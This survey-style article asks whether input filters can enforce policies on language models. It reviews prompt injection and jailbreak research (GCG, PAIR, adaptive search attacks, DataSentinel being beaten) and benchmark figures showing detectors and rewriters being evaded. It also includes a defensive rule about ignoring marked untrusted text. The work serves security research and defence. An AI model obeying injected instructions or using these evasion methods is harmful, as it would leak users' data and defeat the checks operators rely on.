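# Can Input Filters Enforce Policies on Language Model Behaviour?

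## What an input filter is and what enforcing a policy requires

An input filter inspects text or other data before it reaches a language model, and blocks or changes some of it. Companies place such filters in front of chatbots, search assistants and coding tools, usually to enforce a policy, which is a rule about what the system must or must not do. Some policies concern what the model writes, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons. Others concern what a product built around the model does with its access to accounts, files and money. Filters are appealing partly because a developer can add one without retraining the model and can update it the day someone reports a new attack. Whether a filter can guarantee compliance with a policy or only make violations rarer depends on how models process their input and on what the guarantee has to cover.

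Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can search a worker's mailbox, open her files and send messages in her name. Her employer sets one policy, which is that no confidential file may leave the company. Saltzer and Schroeder described this kind of problem in their 1975 tutorial on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, using the example of warehouse reports that a firm must protect from release outside the company. They called it "confinement" to give a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The office assistant is a borrowed program in this sense, but anyone who knows the worker's email address can also give it text to read by emailing her.

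### How a model reads its context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context is everything it reads before producing its next output. For the office assistant, the context consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the worker's request, descriptions of the available tools, and every email or file the tools have returned so far. Ordinary software joins all this into one sequence, with markers showing where each part begins. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats.

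A language model has no built-in mechanism for treating instructions differently from data. As *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out, all tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, which relates each token to others in the context. Any distinction a model makes between a command and a quotation is learned in training from position, formatting conventions and statistical patterns. Vocabulary does little to separate instructions from data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the instruction vocabulary, depending on the tokenizer, also occurs in those messages.

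Databases can enforce a separation between instructions and data. A careless web application builds its database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type a command and have it run, an attack known as SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the visitor's text to the database separately, as data that is never executed. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent separation, because they only ever predict the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark off untrusted passages, and both make attacks harder but don't enforce the separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that delimiters, role labels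 and warnings are useful engineering measures but not a hard security boundary.

Text that a model comes across can therefore change what it does. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes a 2026 experiment by Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials. Its researchers ran AI systems based on five recent models in an imitation of a corporate cloud environment with ten possible attack paths. In some runs, they hid a short passage on a sensitive subject inside a decoy secret. The systems completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs without the passage and in 15% of runs with it. Although the passage worked mainly by triggering the models' own safety refusals, rather than by giving them an order to carry out, a few lines in a stored password field still overrode the task that the operator had set.

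### Detectors, rewriters and sanitisers

Input filters come in three kinds. A detector blocks input that it labels as forbidden. A rewriter rephrases or adds to the user's prompt before passing it on. A sanitiser removes suspected instructions from data such as documents and tool outputs, and lets the rest through.

A plain chat product offers few places to put input filters. The user types a prompt, a detector checks it, a rewriter may add a reminder of the rules, and the model answers. If the product accepts uploads or searches the web, these are further input channels (routes by which data enter the context), and each can have a sanitiser or a second detector.

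The office assistant is an agent, a language model that calls tools and acts on their results over several steps. Suppose the worker asks it to go through the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. A detector finds nothing wrong with the request, and a rewriter appends a line about confidential files. The model first calls the mail tool, and the surrounding software runs the search and returns forty messages, most of them from people outside the company. A sanitiser belongs between the tool and the context, where a detector can also withhold a suspicious message altogether. The model reads what is left and makes another tool call, perhaps to open an attachment, which returns more text. One prompt can lead to dozens of tool results, each containing text that the worker did not write and may never see.

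Checks on the model's answers or proposed tool calls are not input filters, because they run later and use different evidence. This is true even when a vendor sells both in one package.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model break its developer's policy. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the model's input. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the application, and indirect if they arrive in data that the model reads for someone else.

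The second term, prompt injection, dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a command to do something else, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to strangers' text. That same week, people got a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which answered posts about remote work, to publish nonsense and threats. Willison at first hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

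Many people proposed using a second model to catch the attacks, and Willison responded within the week in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*. He argued first that a detector that is itself a language model can be manipulated by the attacker's text in the same way. One example already in circulation addressed both the translating model and the detector in a single message. Second, a filter against injection also blocks innocent material, much as early web forums that removed everything resembling HTML prevented people from discussing HTML. Third, a defence that works 99% of the time fails against people who search for the remaining 1%, and because the models are black boxes, its builder cannot know how large the gap is.

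That argument is strongest against the detectors people were suggesting in 2022, which were general models prompted to detect attacks. A classifier trained only to output a label has no instructions to hijack, but it can still misclassify inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs. Willison himself allowed that 95% might be good enough for some applications.

Most people had assumed that attackers would type their instructions to the model themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that place instructions in material a model retrieves during ordinary work, such as web pages, emails and code repositories. Their attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, worked even when the text was invisible to the person reading the web page. They also noticed that some systems did not apply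 their input filters to retrieved content. They listed personal assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send mail among the likely targets, and the office assistant fits that description.

Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Willison (2024) insisted that the two are different, and the page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his test that an attack is prompt injection only if it joins trusted and untrusted text. *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, by the security vendor Pillar Security, notes that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. The difference matters a lot when choosing a filter. A jailbreak is in the prompt, which is what the filter usually checks. In an indirect injection, the prompt is harmless,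 the user is the victim, and the hostile text comes in by another route. A good score against one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter handles the other.

### Enforcement and risk reduction

A filter enforces a policy if, for every input *x* in the set *X* of inputs an attacker can supply through any channel, no possible run of the system on the filtered version of *x* violates the policy. The definition covers every possible run because most products pick tokens partly at random, so the same input can lead to a violation in one run and not in another. Risk reduction means that violations are less frequent on average with the filter than without it, for inputs drawn from some distribution. The weakness of this claim is that the attacker chooses the distribution.

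Four measurements recur in the literature. A missed attack is a malicious input that the filter lets through. A false alarm is a legitimate input that it blocks or damages. The attack success rate is the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, and this choice can change the result substantially. If a tester tries ten attacks on each of 100 cases, and exactly one attack works in each of 30 cases and none work in the rest, the rate is 3% by attempts and 30% by cases. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes when nobody is attacking it. It has to appear next to the other figures because a filter that blocks everything misses no attacks and enforces every prohibition, but makes the product useless.

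Small failure rates add up over many messages. If each attempt against the office assistant had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success with 100 emails and a 99% chance with 460. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures does better than this. At a 1% false alarm rate, a worker who receives 200 messages a day loses two of them.

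Testing alone cannot turn a low rate into a guarantee. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, argued this about "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into computer systems. Such a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the security of the system is still unknown. The reason, according to Saltzer and Schroeder, is that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who can explain how they reduce it.

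### Three conditions for an input filter

Some security mechanisms do support guarantees. Anderson's model for them, the reference monitor, checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system in use at the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but that check lapsed whenever the supervisor program took over on the user's behalf. The supervisor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. Anderson also thought there was little chance of making a system secure by adding protections after it was built, which is how most input filters are added.

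Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement of constant checking "complete mediation" and noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also advised basing decisions on permission instead of exclusion. If a list of permitted things omits something legitimate, somebody soon complains, but anything missing from a list of forbidden things gets through, possibly without anyone noticing. A detector that looks for known attacks is a list of forbidden things, and David C warns that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack to avoid such a list.

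Security researchers now apply these standards to agents. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that rules written into the prompt satisfy none of Anderson's requirements, which disposes of a rewriter's reminder as a means of enforcement. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes every credible defence at the level of actions as a reference monitor placed where the agent calls its tools. An input filter stands elsewhere, and it judges text instead of requests for access. Carried over to that position, the classic requirements become three conditions:

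1. Every input must pass through the filter.
2. The filter must read each input as the model reads it.
3. The input must settle whether the system will break the policy.

Coverage means that the filter checks everything that enters the model's context, an application of the security principle of complete mediation. If the office assistant's filter checks the worker's prompts and her email but not the text inside attachments, an attacker will use an attachment. Partial coverage is a common fault in agents, and it affects checks on their outputs too. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that the access checks sat in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool blocked still succeeded through the command shell.

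Anderson's list has no direct counterpart to the condition about reading because his monitor hardly needed one. A request to read a particular file has a fixed meaning, and the machine carries out the same request that the monitor checked. With an input filter, one component judges the text and another acts on it. If the model can interpret a message that the detector can't, the detector has in effect checked a different message. A company can also protect a filter's code from tampering by outsiders, but when the filter is itself a language model, the text it inspects can influence its verdict. Li and colleagues reported a related weakness in a model-based permission monitor, which received text that the agent controlled.

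Anderson's monitor also checked the forbidden act itself, at the moment a program attempted it, whereas an input filter has to decide before the model has produced anything. Even a monitor that checks attempted actions is limited. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor for agents, notes that one able only to release or refuse an action can enforce only those policies whose violation is already determined by what has happened so far. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data came from and what the user intended, so such a monitor errs towards either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. An input filter has less information than this monitor. The monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) does check incoming data, but it uses the data's source and its own record of earlier decisions without examining the text, and it also checks the agent's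 outgoing requests.

Suppose the worker writes, "Send Maria the figures for Thursday's meeting." Whether this leads to a breach depends on which file the model selects, whether the company counts that file as confidential, and whether Maria works there. The request contains none of this information, so a filter that checks only the request would have to block it, and nearly every other request to send a file, to guarantee the policy. If the company labels its files reliably, a filter could instead keep every confidential file out of the context. The policy would then hold as long as the assistant could not attach a file without opening it, but the assistant would be no use for the worker's confidential work.

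## Rewriting the user's prompt

A filter can rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it or letting it through unchanged. Researchers began testing rewriters in 2023, after an automated attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) got past the safety training of several chat models. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when appended to a forbidden request. Rewriting looked like an obvious remedy because these strings are mostly gibberish, with no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve.

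### Paraphrasing and retokenising

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried the simplest version. They asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt and gave the paraphrase to the target model. In most cases ChatGPT kept the request and dropped the attack string. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced a harmful answer.

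| Target model | Attack string, no paraphrasing | Attack string, paraphrased | Harmful request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The last column explains the other two. Paraphrasing removed the attack string but left the harmful request in place, so the outcome depended on how the model treated harmful requests without an attack. Vicuna refused nearly all of them, while Alpaca answered nearly all of them and so had few refusals for paraphrasing to restore. Alpaca's small drop from 95% to 88% came from ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request, in which case its refusal replaced the prompt, rather than from the rewording.

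Retokenising changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its text. A tokeniser normally builds tokens by merging character sequences that often occur together. Jain and colleagues skipped some of these merges at random, so a word such as "studying" could reach the model as "study" and "ing". With 40% of merges skipped, the share of successful attacks fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. But Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests that carried no attack string, up from 6%. The models seem to have learned to refuse such requests only in their usual tokenisation. If so, retokenising weakens a defence the models already had.

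Paraphrasing also adds a second language model that reads the attacker's text, so Willison's objection to model-based detectors applies to it. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern and notes the extra computation. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser can manipulate it. They found an input that made Llama 2, their paraphraser, reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be harder if the paraphraser's parameters were secret.

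### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses random noise instead of a paraphraser. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A judge, which can be a classifier or another language model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the user receives one of the answers with the majority label. Because the vote is on answers, SmoothLLM is partly an output check, and its results are only partly due to changing the input.

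Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer, and N the number of copies. The copies are independent, so the probability that the vote comes out harmless is

P = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The vote amplifies whatever the single copies tend to do. With ten copies, an attack that fails on 90% of altered copies gets through about once in 7,000 tries. An attack that fails on only 40% of them gets through 63% of the time, slightly more often than it would against a single altered copy.

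GCG strings are extremely fragile, so rewriting the prompt works well against them. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of the prompt and randomly swapped characters in them, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. PAIR, by contrast, refines the wording of a request in ordinary language until the target complies. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, so some attacks in ordinary language also depend on their exact wording.

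Robey and colleagues also offered a guarantee. They assumed that for each attack string there is a number *k* such that changing *k* or more of its characters always defeats it. They could then calculate α, and therefore P, from *k*, the lengths of the prompt and the string, and the percentage of characters changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. As more characters were changed, the attack success rate fell exponentially without dropping to zero. One of the paper's fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2 levels off at 1.3%.

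Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replaced "always defeats it" with "defeats it with probability at least 1 − ε". In their worked example, ε is 5% once six characters of the string have changed, and ten copies are enough to stop the attack with at least 95% probability. This certificate is more realistic, but it guarantees only a lower rate of violations, which falls short of enforcement. The value of ε also comes from measurements of one attack on one model, and a real attacker can choose an attack that nobody measured. They note that PAIR would need a higher threshold, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies.

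### Reminders, delimiters and repeated instructions

Other rewriters keep the user's words and add text to them. Self-Reminder, which *SafeAligner* (2024) uses as a baseline, puts defensive text before and after the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's instruction after a block of untrusted data, so that the attacker's text is no longer the last thing the model reads. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) uses a technique taken from attackers. A program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and the developer appends that string to every prompt.

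Spotlighting changes the data that accompanies the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes a simple form that puts special symbols at the beginning and end of an untrusted document. A stronger form, called datamarking, inserts a special token throughout the text. In both cases, the system prompt describes the marking to the model. For the office assistant, every email from outside would reach the model with the token inserted throughout, and the system prompt would contain an instruction never to obey text marked this way.

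Marking is meant to show the model where the text came from, but it may work mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's text, as retokenising does. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests in which the software inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of each email. In those tests, the marking worked mainly by breaking up tokens.

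The best recent evidence for adding text to the prompt comes from *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against agents that work through a command shell. One defence enclosed the user's task in brackets, told the agent to follow only the bracketed text, and repeated this rule after every tool result. Averaged over five models, it reduced the share of runs in which the attack influenced the agent from 58.2% to 14.3%. Putting labelled delimiters around each tool result reduced that share by 32.5 percentage points. Paraphrasing the tool results reduced it by only 16.3 points and made two of the five models more vulnerable.

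These are large reductions for a few lines of text, but there are reasons for caution. Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks where agents had been especially vulnerable, and they used static attacks that weren't tuned against the brackets or the reminders. Adaptive attacks have done far better against spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO, as the next section describes. The language model that scored the runs also missed 24 of the 60 compromised runs that human annotators identified in a check sample. That sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 14.3% could still be an underestimate.

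### Why a faithful rewrite preserves the harm

Suppose the worker types, "Send the draft merger agreement to my private address so I can read it on the train." The agreement is confidential, so sending it there would break her employer's policy. A good paraphrase might be, "Forward the merger agreement draft to my personal email for reading while I travel." Following the paraphrase would also break the policy, because the request doesn't depend on particular characters. A paraphraser that made this request harmless would also ruin her request to send the canteen menu to her private address, which has the same form.

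The rewriter could leave the menu alone and change only the request about the agreement, but it would have to know which file is confidential and which address is outside the company. It would then be a detector that edits instead of blocking, and it would miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, as detectors do. ChatGPT acted as a detector when it refused to paraphrase some of Alpaca's prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) finds that random character changes reduce ordinary performance too much for the protection they give, and proposes transformations that preserve meaning instead. These do less damage to legitimate requests, but because they preserve meaning, they also leave a plainly worded harmful request intact.

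The rewriter may not touch an indirect injection, because the attack isn't in the prompt. Paraphrasing the worker's request could still help if it changed which emails the assistant's search returned. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using planted texts that an attacker had optimised to rank highly in search results. Paraphrasing the query made the planted text reach the top five results less often, but the drop was less than 10% on most of their datasets. It disappeared once the attack allowed for several possible paraphrases.

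They also tested agents on the Enron corpus, a large collection of real company emails. The agents often reworded the user's question before searching, but the optimised email still came up almost every time. A cruder attack that copied the expected question into the email reached the top five results for only about 56% to 63% of queries in one task. Rewording seems to hurt attackers who rely on guessing the user's exact words.

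Paraphrasing the planted text itself doesn't help much if the harm comes from what the text claims. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) added a persuasive document containing a false claim to the collection searched by a biomedical question-answering system. Without a defence, the system gave the attacker's answer in 78.3% of cases. Paraphrasing the queries lowered this to 75.1%, and paraphrasing the retrieved documents lowered it to 74.4%. These rates appear to count only questions for which the system retrieved the planted document. This is a hard test for paraphrasing, which is meant to disrupt hidden instructions, because the document contained no commands.

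There is also evidence in favour of paraphrasing. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) reports that it made a new jailbreak less successful on every model tested. On Llama 2 70B, the success rate fell from 75% to 24%. A filter for improbable text could not cleanly separate the jailbreak's prompts from harmless queries, so they were not obvious gibberish. Paraphrasing can remove the wording an attack depends on, even when that wording is fluent, but it keeps the request itself, and some attacks still succeed.

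### Costs to legitimate users

Paraphrasing adds a model call that must finish before the main model can start. SmoothLLM can process its copies of the prompt in parallel, which limits the delay, but it still multiplies the number of queries, typically by up to 20.

Both methods also lose detail from the prompt. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered the quality of answers by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from cases in which ChatGPT answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. SmoothLLM, using 20 copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters changed, lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%.

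Changing characters in the prompt would probably harm an assistant that acts on exact strings more than we would expect from a quiz score. If the worker's 200-character prompt contains a 25-character email address, changing 5% of the characters damages the address in about three copies out of four. A message to a damaged address may bounce, or it may reach a stranger, which could itself break the confidentiality policy.

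Robey and colleagues avoid most of this loss with a variant that uses the altered copies only to detect an attack. If the vote comes out harmless, the variant answers the original prompt. It matched the undefended model on a test of instruction-following.

Additions take less compute, since a reminder needs no second model, but their effect on ordinary work is hard to predict. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the brackets and repeated rule raised the share of user tasks completed by 42 percentage points for one Gemini model and lowered it by 17 for a Gemma model. A company would have to measure the effect on its own model, and again after every model update.

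### A rewritten prompt is still a request

Suppose nobody attacks the office assistant, and a rewriter adds "never send confidential files outside the company" to every prompt. The worker asks the assistant to send the quarterly figures to the auditor. The assistant finds two spreadsheets with similar names, mistakes the confidential one for the public one, and sends it. The added reminder makes such a mistake less likely but can't guarantee that it won't happen.

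Agents also often fail to do what the user plainly asked. When not under attack, the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested completed on average 63% of their tasks according to a language-model judge, and 36% according to automated tests. Many of these failures presumably come from a lack of skill, and failing a task is different from breaking a prohibition. But a policy written into the prompt depends on the same model interpreting and applying an instruction correctly.

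Prompt rewriting reached a mass market in image generators. According to OpenAI's October 2023 system card for DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before they reached the image model, partly to get better pictures and partly to make the prompts comply with OpenAI's guidelines. For instance, it removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms, intentionally changing what users had asked for. OpenAI also used classifiers to check the finished images.

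Google's Gemini is a less certain example of prompt rewriting. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it had produced historically inaccurate pictures. Google said that its tuning to show a range of people had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. This confirms that a diversity goal overrode what users had asked for, but Google did not mention a language model rewriting the prompts.

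## Detecting and blocking harmful input

A detector gives each input a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the input looks more like an attack. Software blocks the input if its score is above a threshold, often 0.5. In the office assistant, blocking could mean dropping one email from the search results, or stopping the task and asking the worker what to do.

Long documents are harder to check because some detectors can read only 512 tokens at a time. The software can leave the rest of the document unchecked, or split the document into windows and use the highest score. Splitting gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that if each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 2,000-word document split into 402 windows has a 98% chance of at least one.

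### How detectors compute the score

The detectors that need the least compute to run are small classifiers. A developer fine-tunes a language model with a few hundred million parameters to tell examples of known attacks from harmless text. PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are all of this type.

A classifier works best on inputs that look like its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, nearly all small classifiers, on several benchmarks. One benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. Another, AgentDojo, simulates an agent whose tools return data such as calendar entries and bank transactions. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard had been trained on 1,116 complete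 BIPIA inputs. It had also been trained on most of the attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu put InjecAgent's attacks inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others, so having seen the attack text gave it no advantage. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2%. It had been trained on tool results with planted instructions, none of them from AgentDojo.

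A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. The developer gives it the input, sometimes with the user's request, and asks whether the input tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. Liu tried this with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in agent tasks. The best small classifiers caught more, and didn't require running a much larger model on every tool result. Willison's objection to model-based detectors still applies, and Liu's static attacks did not test it.

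Perplexity filters look for improbable text. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. GCG's strings have a high perplexity, but a fluent attack gives a filter of this kind little to go on. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested a perplexity filter that used GPT-2 and reported equal rates of missed attacks and false alarms. Both rates were 21% for NeuralExec, an automated attack, and between 55% and 60% for five simpler attacks written by hand, which is worse than guessing.

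Another approach gives a model a secret task and checks whether the input disrupts it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detector, DataSentinel, which asks a separate language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text that follows. DataSentinel treats the text as safe if the model repeats the key and flags it otherwise, since the text has then presumably diverted the model. Its developers fine-tuned the separate model against attacks optimised to get past it, while trying to keep false alarms low. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a simpler version of the test raised a false alarm on about half of harmless inputs.

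### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 99 malicious documents and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents are malicious.

In general, if a share π of all inputs is malicious, the detector catches a share *d* of those, and it raises false alarms on a share *f* of the rest, then

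share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% in the example would add one correct alarm. For half of the alarms to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or one harmless document in ten thousand.

If the company has people review the alarms, they will probably start ignoring them long before they reach the first real attack. If the software blocks automatically, the company loses 9,999 legitimate documents to stop 99 malicious ones, and one attack still gets through. That could be a good trade if a single attack would be ruinous and the documents are replaceable, but it is a poor one for ordinary office mail.

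False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task can involve many inputs. If the assistant reads forty emails to answer one request, and each harmless email has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about a third of such requests will trigger a false alarm. In Liu's tests on simulated tasks, version 2 of Protect AI's detector flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results at its default threshold. Because most tasks needed several results, it would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks. PIGuard flagged one result, a message confirming a password change, with the highest possible score.

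### What moving the threshold trades away

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. PIGuard is an extreme case. At its default threshold, it caught nearly three quarters of the AgentDojo injections in Liu's tests but also flagged 20% of harmless tool results. Raising the threshold until false alarms fell to 1% cut its detection rate to the 2.1% mentioned above.

A company can choose a threshold without any attacks to test by collecting the scores of many harmless inputs and setting the threshold just above 99% of them. This gives a false alarm rate of about 1%, but only for inputs similar to the ones it collected. In Liu's tests, the Protect AI detector flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool results, so a company that had set the threshold using its emails would have had far more false alarms when it added an agent that read tool results.

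Some harmless inputs score so high that no reasonable threshold would let them through. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors that did extremely well on ordinary test data, then tested them on harmless prompts that mentioned security, instructions or the behaviour of AI systems. The best detector blocked about 31% of such prompts drawn from public collections. On a wider set that included prompts written to be difficult, 32.1% scored at least 0.9 and few scored near the middle, so a small change to the threshold could not fix the errors. Such a detector might well block a company's own bulletin warning staff about malicious emails.

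These prompts are a stress test, so the rate for everyday messages should be much lower. But the results show why an average score is a poor guide to buying a detector. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise found that the detectors best at ranking inputs by risk were not always the best when the false alarm rate had to be very low. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, at its default threshold, caught 22.8% of attacks and produced false alarms on 2.9% of harmless inputs. The paper says any model provider would be unlikely to accept blocking that much legitimate use.

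A stricter filter doesn't always give much more protection. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a security vendor's comparison from early 2025, tested every filter at its strictest setting. The input filters on two cloud platforms blocked 91% and 92% of known jailbreaks, but one blocked 0.6% of harmless prompts and the other 13.1%, many of them questions about mathematics.

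### Testing against an attacker who adapts

All of these detection rates come from static attacks, which were written in advance, often for other systems, and may resemble the detector's training data. An attacker who meets a detector can change the attack, and even simple rewording can help. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter that matched known phrases. When a language model paraphrased the attacks, the share that the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to extract the system prompt.

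Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works and have plenty of computing power. They took 12 published defences and tried to break each one with attacks adapted to it. Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist attacks. Four of the defences are detectors, namely Protect AI's, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. DataSentinel and MELON rely on a task that the attacker is assumed not to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs.

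The attacks came from four families. Gradient-based attacks such as GCG use a model's internal calculations to choose tokens. Reinforcement learning attacks train a model to propose text, using a score for each result. Search attacks keep a pool of promising texts and use a language model to generate variations on them. When the search attack faced a detector, it also received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The fourth family was human attacks, from more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

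The automated attacks beat most of the defences most of the time. Static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, failed in 96% of test cases against the gradient-based attack and 98% against reinforcement learning. The three defences that train the model failed in 96% to 100% of cases. The search attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. To beat DataSentinel, the attackers had to keep the secret key intact while making the target model perform a different task. They did both, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. On one model, MELON failed in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95%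 when the attacker knew how it worked.

The next table gives the results for six of these defences on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The success rates are shares of test cases. The search attack had up to 800 attempts at each case, and the median covers only the cases in which that attack succeeded.

| Defence | Success of static attack | Success of search attack | Median attempts until success | Benign utility |
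|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the static attack completely, so a buyer who saw only that test might have thought the problem was solved. It made the attacker work harder, but it also stopped the agent from doing almost half of its legitimate work. The static attack's success rates against spotlighting and sandwiching are well above 1% here because the results also depend on the model. The 1% result for spotlighting came from an agent that ran on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack in every case without any defence, so a test on that model alone could have made a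 filter look effective when it had made no difference.

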